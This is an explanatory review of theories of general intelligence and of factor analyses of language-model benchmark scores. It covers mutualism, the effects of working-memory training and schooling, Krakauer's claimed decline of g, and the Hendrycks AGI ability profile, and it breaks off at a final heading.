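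If practice on one test strengthened every element used in that test equally, a second test that shared half of those elements would gain half as much. Sampling theory therefore allows substantial transfer. It is consistent with experiments that find almost no transfer only if practice mostly improves something specific to the task, such as a good strategy, and leaves the shared elements unchanged.

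Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three other objections. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although tests that use few elements should have low ones. Some apparently unrelated tests, such as searching a picture and searching one's memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these observations are robust. The objections are also weaker against versions of the theory in which tests don't draw their elements at random.

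#### Overlapping processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed such a version, process overlap theory, in 2016. Tests draw on executive processes, such as controlling attention, much more often than on processes for a particular kind of content, such as words or shapes. No single process is necessary for every item on every test, so there is still no general ability (*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) accordingly treats g as an index of many connected processes.

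According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but nothing makes up for a weak executive process. As a simplified example, suppose a person's attention is good enough for 60% of the items on a verbal test and their verbal knowledge is good enough for 90%. If the two are independent, the person solves 54% of the items. Perfect verbal knowledge would raise this only to 60%. Weak attention also lowers the person's scores on spatial and numerical tests, so scores in all three areas correlate.

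On this theory, vocabulary lessons should help only with verbal tests, while better executive processes should help with almost everything. Working memory relies heavily on attention, so training it is a natural way to test the theory.

#### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps others to develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They called this mutualism and borrowed its mathematics from ecology, where a lake can be healthy in every respect because its species support each other. The growth of process i is

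dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum covers all the other processes j.

The left-hand side is the rate at which xᵢ, a person's level in the process, changes over time. The constant aᵢ sets the speed of growth. In the first term, growth accelerates as xᵢ rises and then slows as it approaches Kᵢ, the limit that the process would reach alone. The second term adds the help from other processes, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help from process j. Growth stops when

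xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each process ends at its own limit plus the contributions of the others. Neither the speed of growth nor the starting level affects the end point. This fits the old finding that test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at 18.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew every limit Kᵢ independently, so no common cause existed, and set every link Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. The final scores correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When they divided the processes into four groups and made the links stronger within groups than between them, the scores produced four group factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

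The same equations show why a strong correlation can accompany weak transfer. With links of 0.05, raising one process's limit by one point raises that process by about 1.14 points and each of the others by about 0.19, so training that improves one process by a point improves the others by only about a sixth of a point. Yet the correlation between any two processes is 0.51, which means that a person one point above average in one process will typically be about half a point above average in any other. The correlation is higher because it reflects differences in all 16 limits. Every limit affects every score, so people whose limits are high overall tend to do well in every process, whereas training changes only one limit.

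Transfer could be weaker still in adults. A child may need short-term memory to learn a skill but no longer need it once the skill is automatic. Memory and skill scores would remain correlated, but later memory training could no longer improve the skill. A high loading on g is also a poor guide to which processes to train to raise general ability. In another simulation, a process that strongly influenced all the others had the highest loading, and so did a process that all the others strongly influenced. Training the second kind would barely improve general ability.

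#### Telling the explanations apart

Correlations from a single round of testing can't settle why abilities correlate. Mutualism with equal links between abilities implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, and Thomson's sampling model can produce them too. Studies that follow people over time are more informative because the theories differ in what they predict about growth.

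*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a common-cause model or Cattell's investment theory, which has no obvious place for the effect of vocabulary on reasoning. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies were observational, so a good school or a bookish home could have improved both abilities.

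Gilles Gignac has objected that g is already stable at age three, when the correlations should still be forming if mutualism is right. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute that mutualism implies such late forming. In some of the 2006 simulations, the correlations reached full strength before average scores had risen much, so early stability may not count against the theory. The explanations are also compatible, since tests may well share processes that help each other develop, and some of those processes may matter far more than others.

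### Practice on one skill

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained a handful of people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The participants got better with practice, but they improved less, and less consistently, at judging larger areas or other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. The experiments were small and lacked modern controls, but larger studies have mostly supported their findings.

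Researchers have most thoroughly tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It correlates strongly with fluid ability, so many researchers hoped that training it would improve people's reasoning. A common exercise is the n-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and responds whenever the current one matches the one n places earlier.

In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises their comparisons of trained groups with active control groups, who did some other activity. The trained groups were ahead by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, which is equivalent to 12 points on the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. They were ahead by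 about 0.3 standard deviations (4.5 points) on other working-memory tasks. Their lead averaged less than 0.1 standard deviations (1.5 points) on reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

The measured effect of training depends heavily on the control group. In adults, the effect on nonverbal ability was 0.10 against active controls and 0.20 against people who did nothing. For n-back training, the effects were 0.15 and 0.26, respectively. Participants who know they are having special training may try harder on the final tests, and using active controls removes some of that difference in effort.

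Even the small remaining effect may be overestimated. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one test of nonverbal ability. In four of the five, the control group's score fell by more than the trained group's score rose. If the control group drops four points and the trained group gains two, the calculated benefit is six points, although four of those points come from an unexplained decline in people who had no training.

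In an earlier meta-analysis, Jacky Au and colleagues interpreted the evidence more favourably, and the dispute continues. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet looked beyond working memory to chess and music lessons, and reached a negative conclusion similar to that of Melby-Lervåg and colleagues. Better-designed studies tended to find smaller benefits for unrelated abilities, and the average benefit was close to zero in comparisons with active control groups.

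Individual studies often have too few participants to detect small transfer effects. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects*, gave ten training sessions to 42 children aged 8 to 10 and compared them with 27 others. The trained children improved in working memory but not in intelligence. With groups of this size, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the study is evidence against a large benefit but provides little evidence about a benefit of 0.1.

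The meta-analyses are strong evidence that practising a memory task does little for reasoning, but weaker evidence that working memory itself is irrelevant to reasoning, because the training barely improved working memory. If each standard deviation of working memory raised reasoning by 0.6 standard deviations, a gain of 0.3 on untrained memory tasks would raise reasoning by only 0.18, which isn't far above the observed 0.10 to 0.15. Most of the benefit was already lost between the trained task and other memory tests. The training was also brief, totalling 10 to 12 hours in the studies that *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* discusses, and much longer programmes might do more.

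### A year of schooling

School lasts far longer than any of these programmes, and it does raise test scores. This is hard to show because children with higher scores also tend to stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates, from more than 600,000 people, that dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias |
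|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling, adjusted for an earlier test | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| People before and after a change in compulsory schooling | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 | 4.24 |

In the 1960s, Norway changed its law to add two years of compulsory schooling, which municipalities introduced at different times. Young men took an intelligence test at the start of military service, so researchers could compare those who had grown up under the old and new rules. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each additional year of schooling.

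The cut-off comparison uses children who are almost the same age but a school year apart. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with age within one year group, extend that trend past the cut-off date, and treat any extra jump as the effect of school. In a study of over 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

The figure of 5.23 points probably overstates the lasting benefit. Children in the cut-off studies were about 10 years old when tested, and many of the tests covered material that schools teach directly. The gain on those tests was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others. None of these studies followed the children into adulthood. The studies of changes in the law tested people at an average age of 48 and found no sign that the benefit faded, but they mostly concern pupils who would otherwise have left school early. No one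 knows whether the gains from successive years add up, so multiplying two points by twelve years is unjustified.

The lowest estimate may also be too high, because the earlier test is an imperfect measure of ability. Suppose university has no effect on intelligence, future graduates have an average IQ of 110 and other people 100, and 80% of the variation in early scores within each group reflects real differences. Among people who scored 105 on the early test, the graduates' true average is 106 and the other group's is 104. The graduates will therefore average two points higher on a later test, even with no effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* takes this measurement error into account and finds a smaller benefit from higher education.

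Researchers can also estimate the effect of schooling on intelligence from genetic variants that are more common in people who stay at school longer, using them somewhat like a natural experiment. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses this method and reports a gain of about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling, as well as an effect of intelligence on schooling. The estimates can be wrong if the variants also affect intelligence other than through schooling. Still, the different approaches agree well enough that schooling very likely has some real effect.

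### General ability or separate skills

A higher IQ score could come from an increase in general ability or from several separate improvements. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell which because most of the studies they analyzed reported individual tests and didn't estimate g. Ritchie and colleagues had addressed the question directly in 2015. The participants had nearly all taken an intelligence test at age 11, as part of a 1947 Scottish survey, and at about 70 they took the ten tests described earlier. The researchers compared three statistical models, all adjusted for the score at age 11.

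| Route from schooling to later scores | AIC |
|---|---|
| Through g only | 53,515.4 |
| Through g, with extra direct effects on two tests | 53,506.2 |
| Direct effects on seven tests, none through g | 53,496.3 |

AIC measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for each added parameter, so lower values are better. The model without any effect on g had the lowest AIC. Schooling was most strongly associated with remembering a story, and was not associated with three tests of short-term and working memory.

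The evidence against an effect on g is weaker than this ranking suggests. The three models were almost equally good on measures of absolute fit. When the researchers adjusted each test separately for the score at age 11, the best model's advantage over the second shrank from 9.9 AIC points to 1.8. They also had only one test from childhood, and nearly 60 years of work, ageing and other experience separated it from the later ones, so an early effect on general ability could have faded.

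If schooling acts only through g, as the losing models assume, each test should improve in proportion to its loading on g, so a test with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. The results count against that proportion, but they don't show that the benefits were narrow, since seven of the ten tests improved. If mutualism is right, some of those improvements could have spread from one ability to another, and the direct effects in the best model would include them.

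Average IQ scores have risen by roughly one standard deviation per generation, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the abilities that rose most tended to have lower loadings on g. Large, lasting gains are therefore possible without the even gains across abilities that a rise in a common cause would produce.

In the studies of changes in the law, an extra year of school raised scores on fluid tests, which include reasoning, memory and speed, by 2.3 points. That is a broader benefit than 10 or 12 hours of n-back practice produces. But pupils spend hundreds of hours a year on reading, mathematics, science and other subjects, and they also practise concentrating and sitting tests, so many separate improvements could raise scores across a wide range of tests even if none of them carried over far.

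## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Since 2023, researchers have applied psychologists' statistical methods to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They usually find that one dimension accounts for a large part of the variation in scores, with estimates ranging from about half to 90%. Much of that range comes from the choice of method, models and tests.

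### Principal components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. Suppose three tests all correlate with each other at 0.8. Rescaling each test to have a variance of 1 gives a total variance of 3. The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win, and in this case equal weights are best. The first component is therefore (x + y + z)/√3, where x, y and z are the rescaled scores, and its variance is

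(3 + 6 × 0.8)/3 = 2.6

The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. One option is the difference between two tests, (x − y)/√2, whose variance is (2 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2. The third component also has a variance of 0.2. The three variances, called eigenvalues, add up to the number of tests, so the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance.

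If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the first principal component explains a share (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. For the same r, this share is larger when there are fewer tests. At r = 0.5, it is 67% for three tests and 52% for thirty.

Factor analysis models each score with a test-specific part, as Spearman's equation does, and tries to explain only what the tests have in common. In the example, a single factor with a loading of about 0.89 on every test reproduces all three correlations exactly. It explains 80% of the total variance but 100% of the shared variance. The same scores can thus yield 87%, 80% or 100%, depending on the method and on whether the percentage is of total or shared variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that PCA amounts to a factor analysis with no test-specific error. With PCA, a quirk in one test's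 wording or answer format can therefore affect the estimated ability.

### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public set of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance: comprehension (33%), language modelling, mostly predicting ordinary text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The researchers concluded that models don't have one uniform ability. But the factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy.

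Models with instruction tuning tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, this post-training step improved reasoning but weakened language modelling.

The sample of 29 language models was too small to give much confidence in the results. By Kearns's way of counting, a three-factor model of 27 tasks has 111 quantities to estimate. Seventeen of the language models also came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The factor model scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, and psychologists usually require at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found broadly the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 language models.

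Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Removing near-duplicates left 591 models. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of MMLU questions, and the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73.

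Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from the psychological literature, with a general factor above them, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests, a weaker factor for reading and knowledge, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Because they chose this model after seeing the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

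Scores correlate more strongly across models than across people partly because the benchmarks are more reliable than human tests. The observed correlation between two tests equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.75 would appear as about 0.73 if both tests had a reliability of 0.97, the median in this study, but as 0.60 if both had a reliability of 0.80, which is more typical of human tests. The drop from 0.73 to 0.60 accounts for about half of the gap between 0.73 and the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people.

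The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, casts doubt on what the tests measured, because it was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Correcting for their imperfect reliability raises it only to about 0.44. European and American history, by contrast, correlated at 0.97. Similarity of content can't be the main reason some of these tests correlated more strongly than others.

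Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had a practical aim, which was to predict how models would do on hard tasks without training any new ones. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models, fresh from pretraining, from 21 families. (A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes.) The first component held nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three held about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training. With a single component, their model is

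S = θ · log C + ν

score = σ(β · S + α)

where C is the training computation and S is the model's capability. The constants θ and ν differ between families, so some families gain more than others from the same increase in computation. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, while β and α depend on the task. With invented values of β = 2 and α = −2, a model with S = 0 scores 12%, one with S = 1 scores 50%, and one with S = 2 scores 88%. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in large models may therefore lie on a smooth curve. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks as an agent.

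The first component is more than a statistical summary because it is linked to the amount of computation used in training. But this link doesn't explain why the scores rise together, since a model trained with more computation has usually been trained on more text about every subject.

### A possible decline since 2024

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024 and did much better on some tests than on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor had weakened as a result. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond). Among these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The benchmarks had almost equal weights on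 this component, so a model's position on it is close to the model's average score.

To remove the effect of steady improvement, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's difference from the line. If the line for MATH is at 60% on a model's release date and the model scores 70%, it counts as +10. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%. Without GPQA Diamond, 22 models had complete scores on the remaining four benchmarks, and the same adjustment lowered the share from 93% to 81%. All the correlations stayed positive.

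He then split the 22 models into four periods and repeated the four-benchmark analysis within each.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The decline in the paper's title is the fall from 92% to 64%. Krakauer attributes it to developers' methods becoming less alike as they moved from a common recipe of larger models and more data towards reasoning models, tools and specialised training.

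Four models are too few to support the last figure. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component would hold about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always line up to some extent. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 and treats it as a hint of a second factor, but this value is too high. The four eigenvalues have to add up to 4, and a first component with 64% of the total leaves only 1.44 for the other three. The values for the other periods are inflated in a way that suggests mistakenly dividing by n in one place and n − 1 in another, and correcting this lowers 1.88 to 1.41. Four models can differ in only three independent directions, so the average eigenvalue among those three is 1.33 whatever the data. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

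Another result in Krakauer's paper counts against the recent decline he describes. When he adds the models one at a time in order of release and recalculates after each, the first component's share of the variance on the four benchmarks never drops below 90%. It peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. Krakauer attributes this to the older models, which stay in the pool and hide the decline.

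The range of ability among models affects the figures for single periods as well as the pooled figure. Suppose general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test adds unrelated variation of 5 points. Two tests then correlate at 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and the first component of four tests explains 85% of the variance. If competition brings the models closer together, so that general ability varies by only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the share to 62.5%, even though the abilities are related in the same way as before. The leading models of late 2024 were all near the top of MMLU and GSM8K, so their range of ability had very likely narrowed somewhat.

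Krakauer's better evidence compares the two middle periods, with seven models in each, on all five benchmarks. The share fell from 92% to 77%. Some of the 92% may come from progress over time, because the first of these periods lasted 13 months and MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year across his data. Krakauer argues that progress can't explain the fall because a six-month period contains almost no trend, but that argument doesn't apply to a period of 13 months. Chance could also have a large effect with so few models. In a sample of seven, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96. The data therefore don't establish a decline, though a modest one is plausible.

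#### Trade-offs beneath the general factor

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of trade-offs between models' abilities, such as between knowledge and code.

However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When scores are measured from a model's own average, a model that is above that average on one test must be below it on at least one other. For K tests that all correlate equally, the correlations left after removing the first component are −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The observed average correlation is almost the same, so it isn't evidence of a trade-off.

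The exceptions were MATH and GPQA Diamond, which still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which correlated at 0.53. Models that do unusually well at competition mathematics for their overall level also tend to do unusually well at hard science questions, and the same holds for school arithmetic and writing short programs. The link between competition mathematics and science was much weaker among models from mid-2024 than among those from the year before, so it may depend on which models are sampled.

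Parallel analysis, the standard check for further factors, could not have found a second one here. It shuffles each test's scores among the models many times and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those from the shuffled data. With five tests, the threshold for the second component was 1.48. The five eigenvalues sum to 5 and the first was 4.50, which left only 0.50 for the other four. Ilić and Gignac's results show the same weakness, since parallel analysis indicated one factor for their data but a one-factor model fitted badly.

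Krakauer emphasizes a "rotation" of the general factor, a shift in how much each benchmark contributes to it, and links this to models handing work to tools. The largest rotation was 6.4 degrees, when DeepSeek-V3 was added to the sample. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights are nearly identical. The rotation also depends on one model, and the study didn't measure tool use.

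### Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks

Epoch AI applied PCA to benchmarks created since 2023, which cover computer use, games and video understanding as well as mathematics and code. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. This share is lower than Krakauer's 90% partly because there were many more tests, but more varied and more recent tests evidently also have less in common. If all pairs of tests in each set were equally correlated, 90% of the variance on five tests would imply a correlation of about 0.87, while half of the variance on several dozen would imply about 0.5.

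A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It noted that Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and took this as slight evidence that each ability needs its own investment.

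In a separate analysis, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and measured how similarly they rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Epoch AI reverses these figures in its description of the method, but its summary describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them, which makes sense only if 0.79 is the figure within categories.

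The small difference suggests that a model's rank in coding predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does. Some of the individual correlations are very uncertain, because Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks that shared as few as five models. Two unrelated rankings of five models reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The medians are more reliable, though the wide range of release dates inflates them too.

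### Release date and model size

Krakauer's detrending is good evidence that the general factor does not only reflect the steady improvement of models over time. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark, but a strong first component remained after Krakauer removed this trend.

Subtracting a straight-line trend removes only steady progress. Krakauer reports that overall scores began to rise faster around the middle of 2024. If scores on several benchmarks sped up together, models from the same period would fall on the same side of the line on all of them, and time would still produce correlations. Detrending may also remove too much. If models did gain in general ability from year to year, detrending discards that gain along with the coincidental progress, and 77% is an underestimate.

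Detrending doesn't address the other objections. For example, models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, and a larger model usually does better on everything. Kearns examined the effect of size in 4,395 models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and questions on which early language models did worse than people. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict, it fell to 0.48.

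An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then built a model in which size influences the abilities and the scores follow an S-shaped curve. In this model, the dominant factor split into two of similar strength. Kearns concludes that the general factor was only a proxy for model size, and extends this conclusion to the one Ilić and Gignac found.

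Kearns's own results suggest a different reason for the break-up. The new model included two changes, and the thesis also reports results with only one of them. The percentages are proportions of the shared variance.

| Scores | Size included | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72% | 16% |
| Adjusted for the S-shaped curve | No | 41% | 37% |
| Adjusted for the S-shaped curve | Yes | 41% | 36% |

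The dominant factor split in two before size was added to the statistical model. The split came almost entirely from the adjustment, which stretches score differences near the guessing level and near a perfect score. Both new factors were clearly related to size. They may also have a general factor above them, because this kind of analysis can divide shared variance among several correlated factors in many equally good ways.

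Size predicted 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, leaving more than half unexplained. After adjustment for size, the first eigenvalue of the 19 tasks fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% of the total variance to 49%, which is still a large general component. A better measure of scale than parameter count might well account for more, since models of equal size can differ enormously in how much text they were trained on. Kearns's model predicted scores on omitted tasks somewhat better than Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

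A general ability could exist even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Larger networks might learn better methods that they can use on every task, in which case size improves scores by raising general ability. They might instead store more of each subject, in which case size raises many separate abilities at once. Controlling for size removes the resulting correlations between scores in either case, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

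### Related models and shared data

Factor analysis normally assumes that cases are independent, as people in a random sample roughly are, but many public models are fine-tuned copies of the same few base models. Suppose a sample contains 100 versions of one base model and 100 of another, and the first is better at both law and algebra. Scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly across the 200 models, but the data contain only one comparison, between the two base models. A significance test that assumes 200 independent cases will greatly overstate the evidence for the correlation.

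Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of the models to reduce the number of near-identical copies, and found much the same results in their final sample as in two larger ones of 1,599 and 2,415 models. Near-identical copies therefore don't explain the strength of their general factor. But the last step in their selection compared the models' names and sizes, so two versions of the same base model could both stay in if their names were different enough. Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results, so that sample of 4,395 models contains far fewer independent cases. Ruan and colleagues' sample has less of this problem because it consists of base models from 21 families, although models of different sizes within a family are still closely related. None of these studies reports an analysis with a single model from each family, which would be a simple check.

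Shared ancestry could also explain part of Epoch AI's second component. The five models that score highest on it are successive models from one company, which probably reused much of its data and many of its methods. The component may therefore reflect how that company develops its models more than a general difference among models.

Another problem is that nearly all developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text. Krakauer notes that this could make scores correlate even if models had no common mechanism for solving the tasks. Text that all models share can't explain why some score higher than others, so the correlation would come from differences in the amount of text, since more text usually includes more on every subject. Detrending removes this effect only to the extent that the amount of data grew steadily with time.

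Experiments that change the data for one subject avoid the problem. When Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite-3.3, adding code also improved mathematics, but leaving out code and science lowered the science score while mathematics improved. Scores that rise together across public models can therefore diverge when a developer trains for one subject alone.

### Saturated, contaminated and missing scores

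A benchmark stops distinguishing between models when most of them score near the maximum. The remaining differences come largely from ambiguous questions and luck, which lowers the benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks. Krakauer's curve for the best MMLU scores levels off at about 94%. Saturation therefore tends to hide a general factor and could produce an apparent decline like the one he reports. If anything, detrending with a straight line makes this worse, because the line keeps rising after the scores have stopped rising.

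Test contamination can weaken or strengthen the correlations between benchmarks. If one benchmark leaks into a model's training data, the model's score rises on that benchmark alone, which weakens the correlations. Factor analysis can assign some of this rise to the test-specific part of the score, a component that PCA lacks. But a developer who trains on one popular benchmark may well train on several. Scores on those benchmarks then rise together, and the increase will appear as general ability under both methods. Controlling for release date does not solve this problem, because models from the same month can differ in how much test material was in their training data.

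Missing scores matter most for studies of leading commercial models, because developers choose which results to publish. Krakauer's table contains fewer than half of the possible scores. He analyzed only models with complete results, which avoids having to estimate missing scores but excludes most of the newest models, because developers no longer report older tests such as GSM8K. The highest-scoring models in his five-benchmark analysis are o1-preview, from September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. His figure of 77% for "the current state of the field" is therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

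Ruan and colleagues estimated less than 1% of their scores, too few to matter much. Epoch AI required only eight scores per model and estimated the rest from the five most similar models. If a model does well on mathematics and code but has no score for video, it receives roughly the video score of other models that do well on both. This assumes that the abilities are correlated, which is what the analysis is meant to test, so it probably enlarges the first component. It could also strengthen the second, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. Repeating the analysis on a smaller set of models and benchmarks with no missing scores would show how much either component depends on the estimates.

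## Measuring models against a list of human abilities

An ability profile describes a single model, whereas a factor analysis needs many models because it looks for patterns in how their scores vary together. To make a profile, the tester tests the model on each ability in a list and reports the results side by side, much as a psychologist's report on one patient might show a good vocabulary next to a poor memory. If every model scores zero on a test, that test contributes nothing to a factor analysis because the scores don't vary, but the zero is the most obvious weakness in each model's profile.

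### Ten domains of equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It bases this definition on a profile of abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy of abilities with Cattell's fluid and crystallised abilities and underlies most clinical intelligence tests. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the profile leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that psychologists include, such as smell and touch. Each of the ten remaining domains is worth 10 points.

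| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explaining the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Grade-school word problems, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Completing an abstract pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
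| Long-term memory storage | Answering questions about a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

At least 12 of the 30 points that separate the two models come from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment. Of these, 10 are for visual and auditory processing, and 2 are for holding images in working memory and linking them to words or sounds. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

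Many of the points depend on a pass mark, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model can barely do the task. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a model has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. GPT-5 got none of these points, but neither would a model that scored 95% on four of the benchmarks and 79% on the fifth. The 4 points for not inventing facts require an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions, so a model with a 6% error rate gets zero, just like one with a 60% error rate.

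The zero for memory storage has a simpler cause. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so nothing from one session remains in the next unless the surrounding software saves it. The test takes place in a new session, after the equivalent of two days or a week of other activity, and without external tools. A person with this score would have severe amnesia, but a model's score mostly reflects how developers deploy it. Hendrycks and colleagues still consider the lack of memory storage perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. They say developers' workaround of putting long records of earlier work into the model's input is expensive and fails for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

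There seem to be no later official scores. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model that was then a year old.

A high total wouldn't show that learning transfers, either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that the profile measures coverage of many domains and does not require a model to cope with new conditions. A developer could in principle reach 100% by training separately for every domain, even if training in one domain didn't improve performance in any other.

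### How an average hides a zero

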